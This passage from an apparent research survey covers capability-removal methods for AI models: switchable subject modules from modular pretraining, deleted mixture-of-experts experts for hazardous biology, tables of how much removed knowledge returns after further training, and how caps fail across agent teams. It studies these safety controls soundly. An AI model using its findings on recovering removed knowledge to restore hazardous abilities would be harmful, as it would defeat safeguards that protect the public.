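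In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. One of their models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. An operator can switch each module on or off, so four modules give 16 versions of the model from one training run. A virologist could use a version with the virology module switched on while the public uses a version without it.

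With complete labels, the method worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data for each version. With labels on only half the data, it worked much better than filtering. On subjects whose modules were turned off, the model performed like an ordinary model that had received 60% of the training, compared with 85% for filtering. Both figures are well above zero, partly because general knowledge of language and science helps with any subject. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the remaining ability in the removed subjects shrank relative to that of an ordinary model of the same size.

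Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of the removed material, and they expect more would restore part of the ability. They have not tried the method on the largest models or checked whether its effects last through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also note that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily, such as making vaccines and making biological weapons.

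### Removing knowledge from finished models

Both methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started with existing mixture-of-experts models. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that were more active on hazardous texts than on ordinary ones. They then trained the models further, updating only the new experts on hazardous texts and only the old experts on ordinary texts, while the router learned to send hazardous material to the new experts. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used a light form of RMU to clean up what remained.

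The cleanup was essential because the knowledge was in both the experts and the rest of the model. On Qwen3.5, deleting the experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 83% to 63%. Cleaning up the rest of the model as well lowered it to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Putting the deleted experts back into the cleaned model raised accuracy to 81%.

Jin and colleagues then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, after removing the life-science material. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous biology test for two setups. They either restored the deleted experts during this training and removed them afterward, or trained the public model without those experts.

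| Model | Original | After removal | Trained with the experts, then removed | Trained without the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83% | 32% | 43% | 63% |
| Intern-S2 | 83% | 30% | 55% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 | 79% | 34% | 41% | 56% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the smaller rebound, from 32% to 43% on Qwen3.5, which is the right figure for a developer who finishes all training before release. But people who download a public model don't have the deleted experts, so the last column is closer to their situation. In that column, ordinary training without biology lessons restored about half the lost accuracy on Gemma 4 and more than half on the other two models. Someone who trained the model on hazardous biology would probably recover more. The method still did better than the cleanup alone, after which the same training brought Qwen3.5 back to 79%.

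Removal also took away useful knowledge. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by four to six percentage points, mostly on biology and health questions. On those subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68% after removal, while a version that had received only the cleanup scored 86%. A public model without hazardous biology knowledge may therefore be a worse assistant for doctors and biology students. For cybersecurity, accuracy on the knowledge test fell by at most 2.4 points.

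### Capped parts in a team

These experiments tested single models. In a team, an agent that lacks an ability may be able to ask another agent for help or look the information up. To keep an ability out of the team, the designer has to keep it out of every member and every tool the members can use. The team's cap therefore fails if any one member's cap fails. If ten agents each have a cap that holds with 99% probability, and the caps fail independently, all ten hold only about 90% of the time.

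The risk is lower if a harmful project needs several abilities at once. Suppose it needs three, and the team lacks each one unless a separate cap fails. The project can go ahead only if all three caps fail, so each cap backs up the others. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If they fail only together, because the same round of retraining undoes all three, the chance is 1%.
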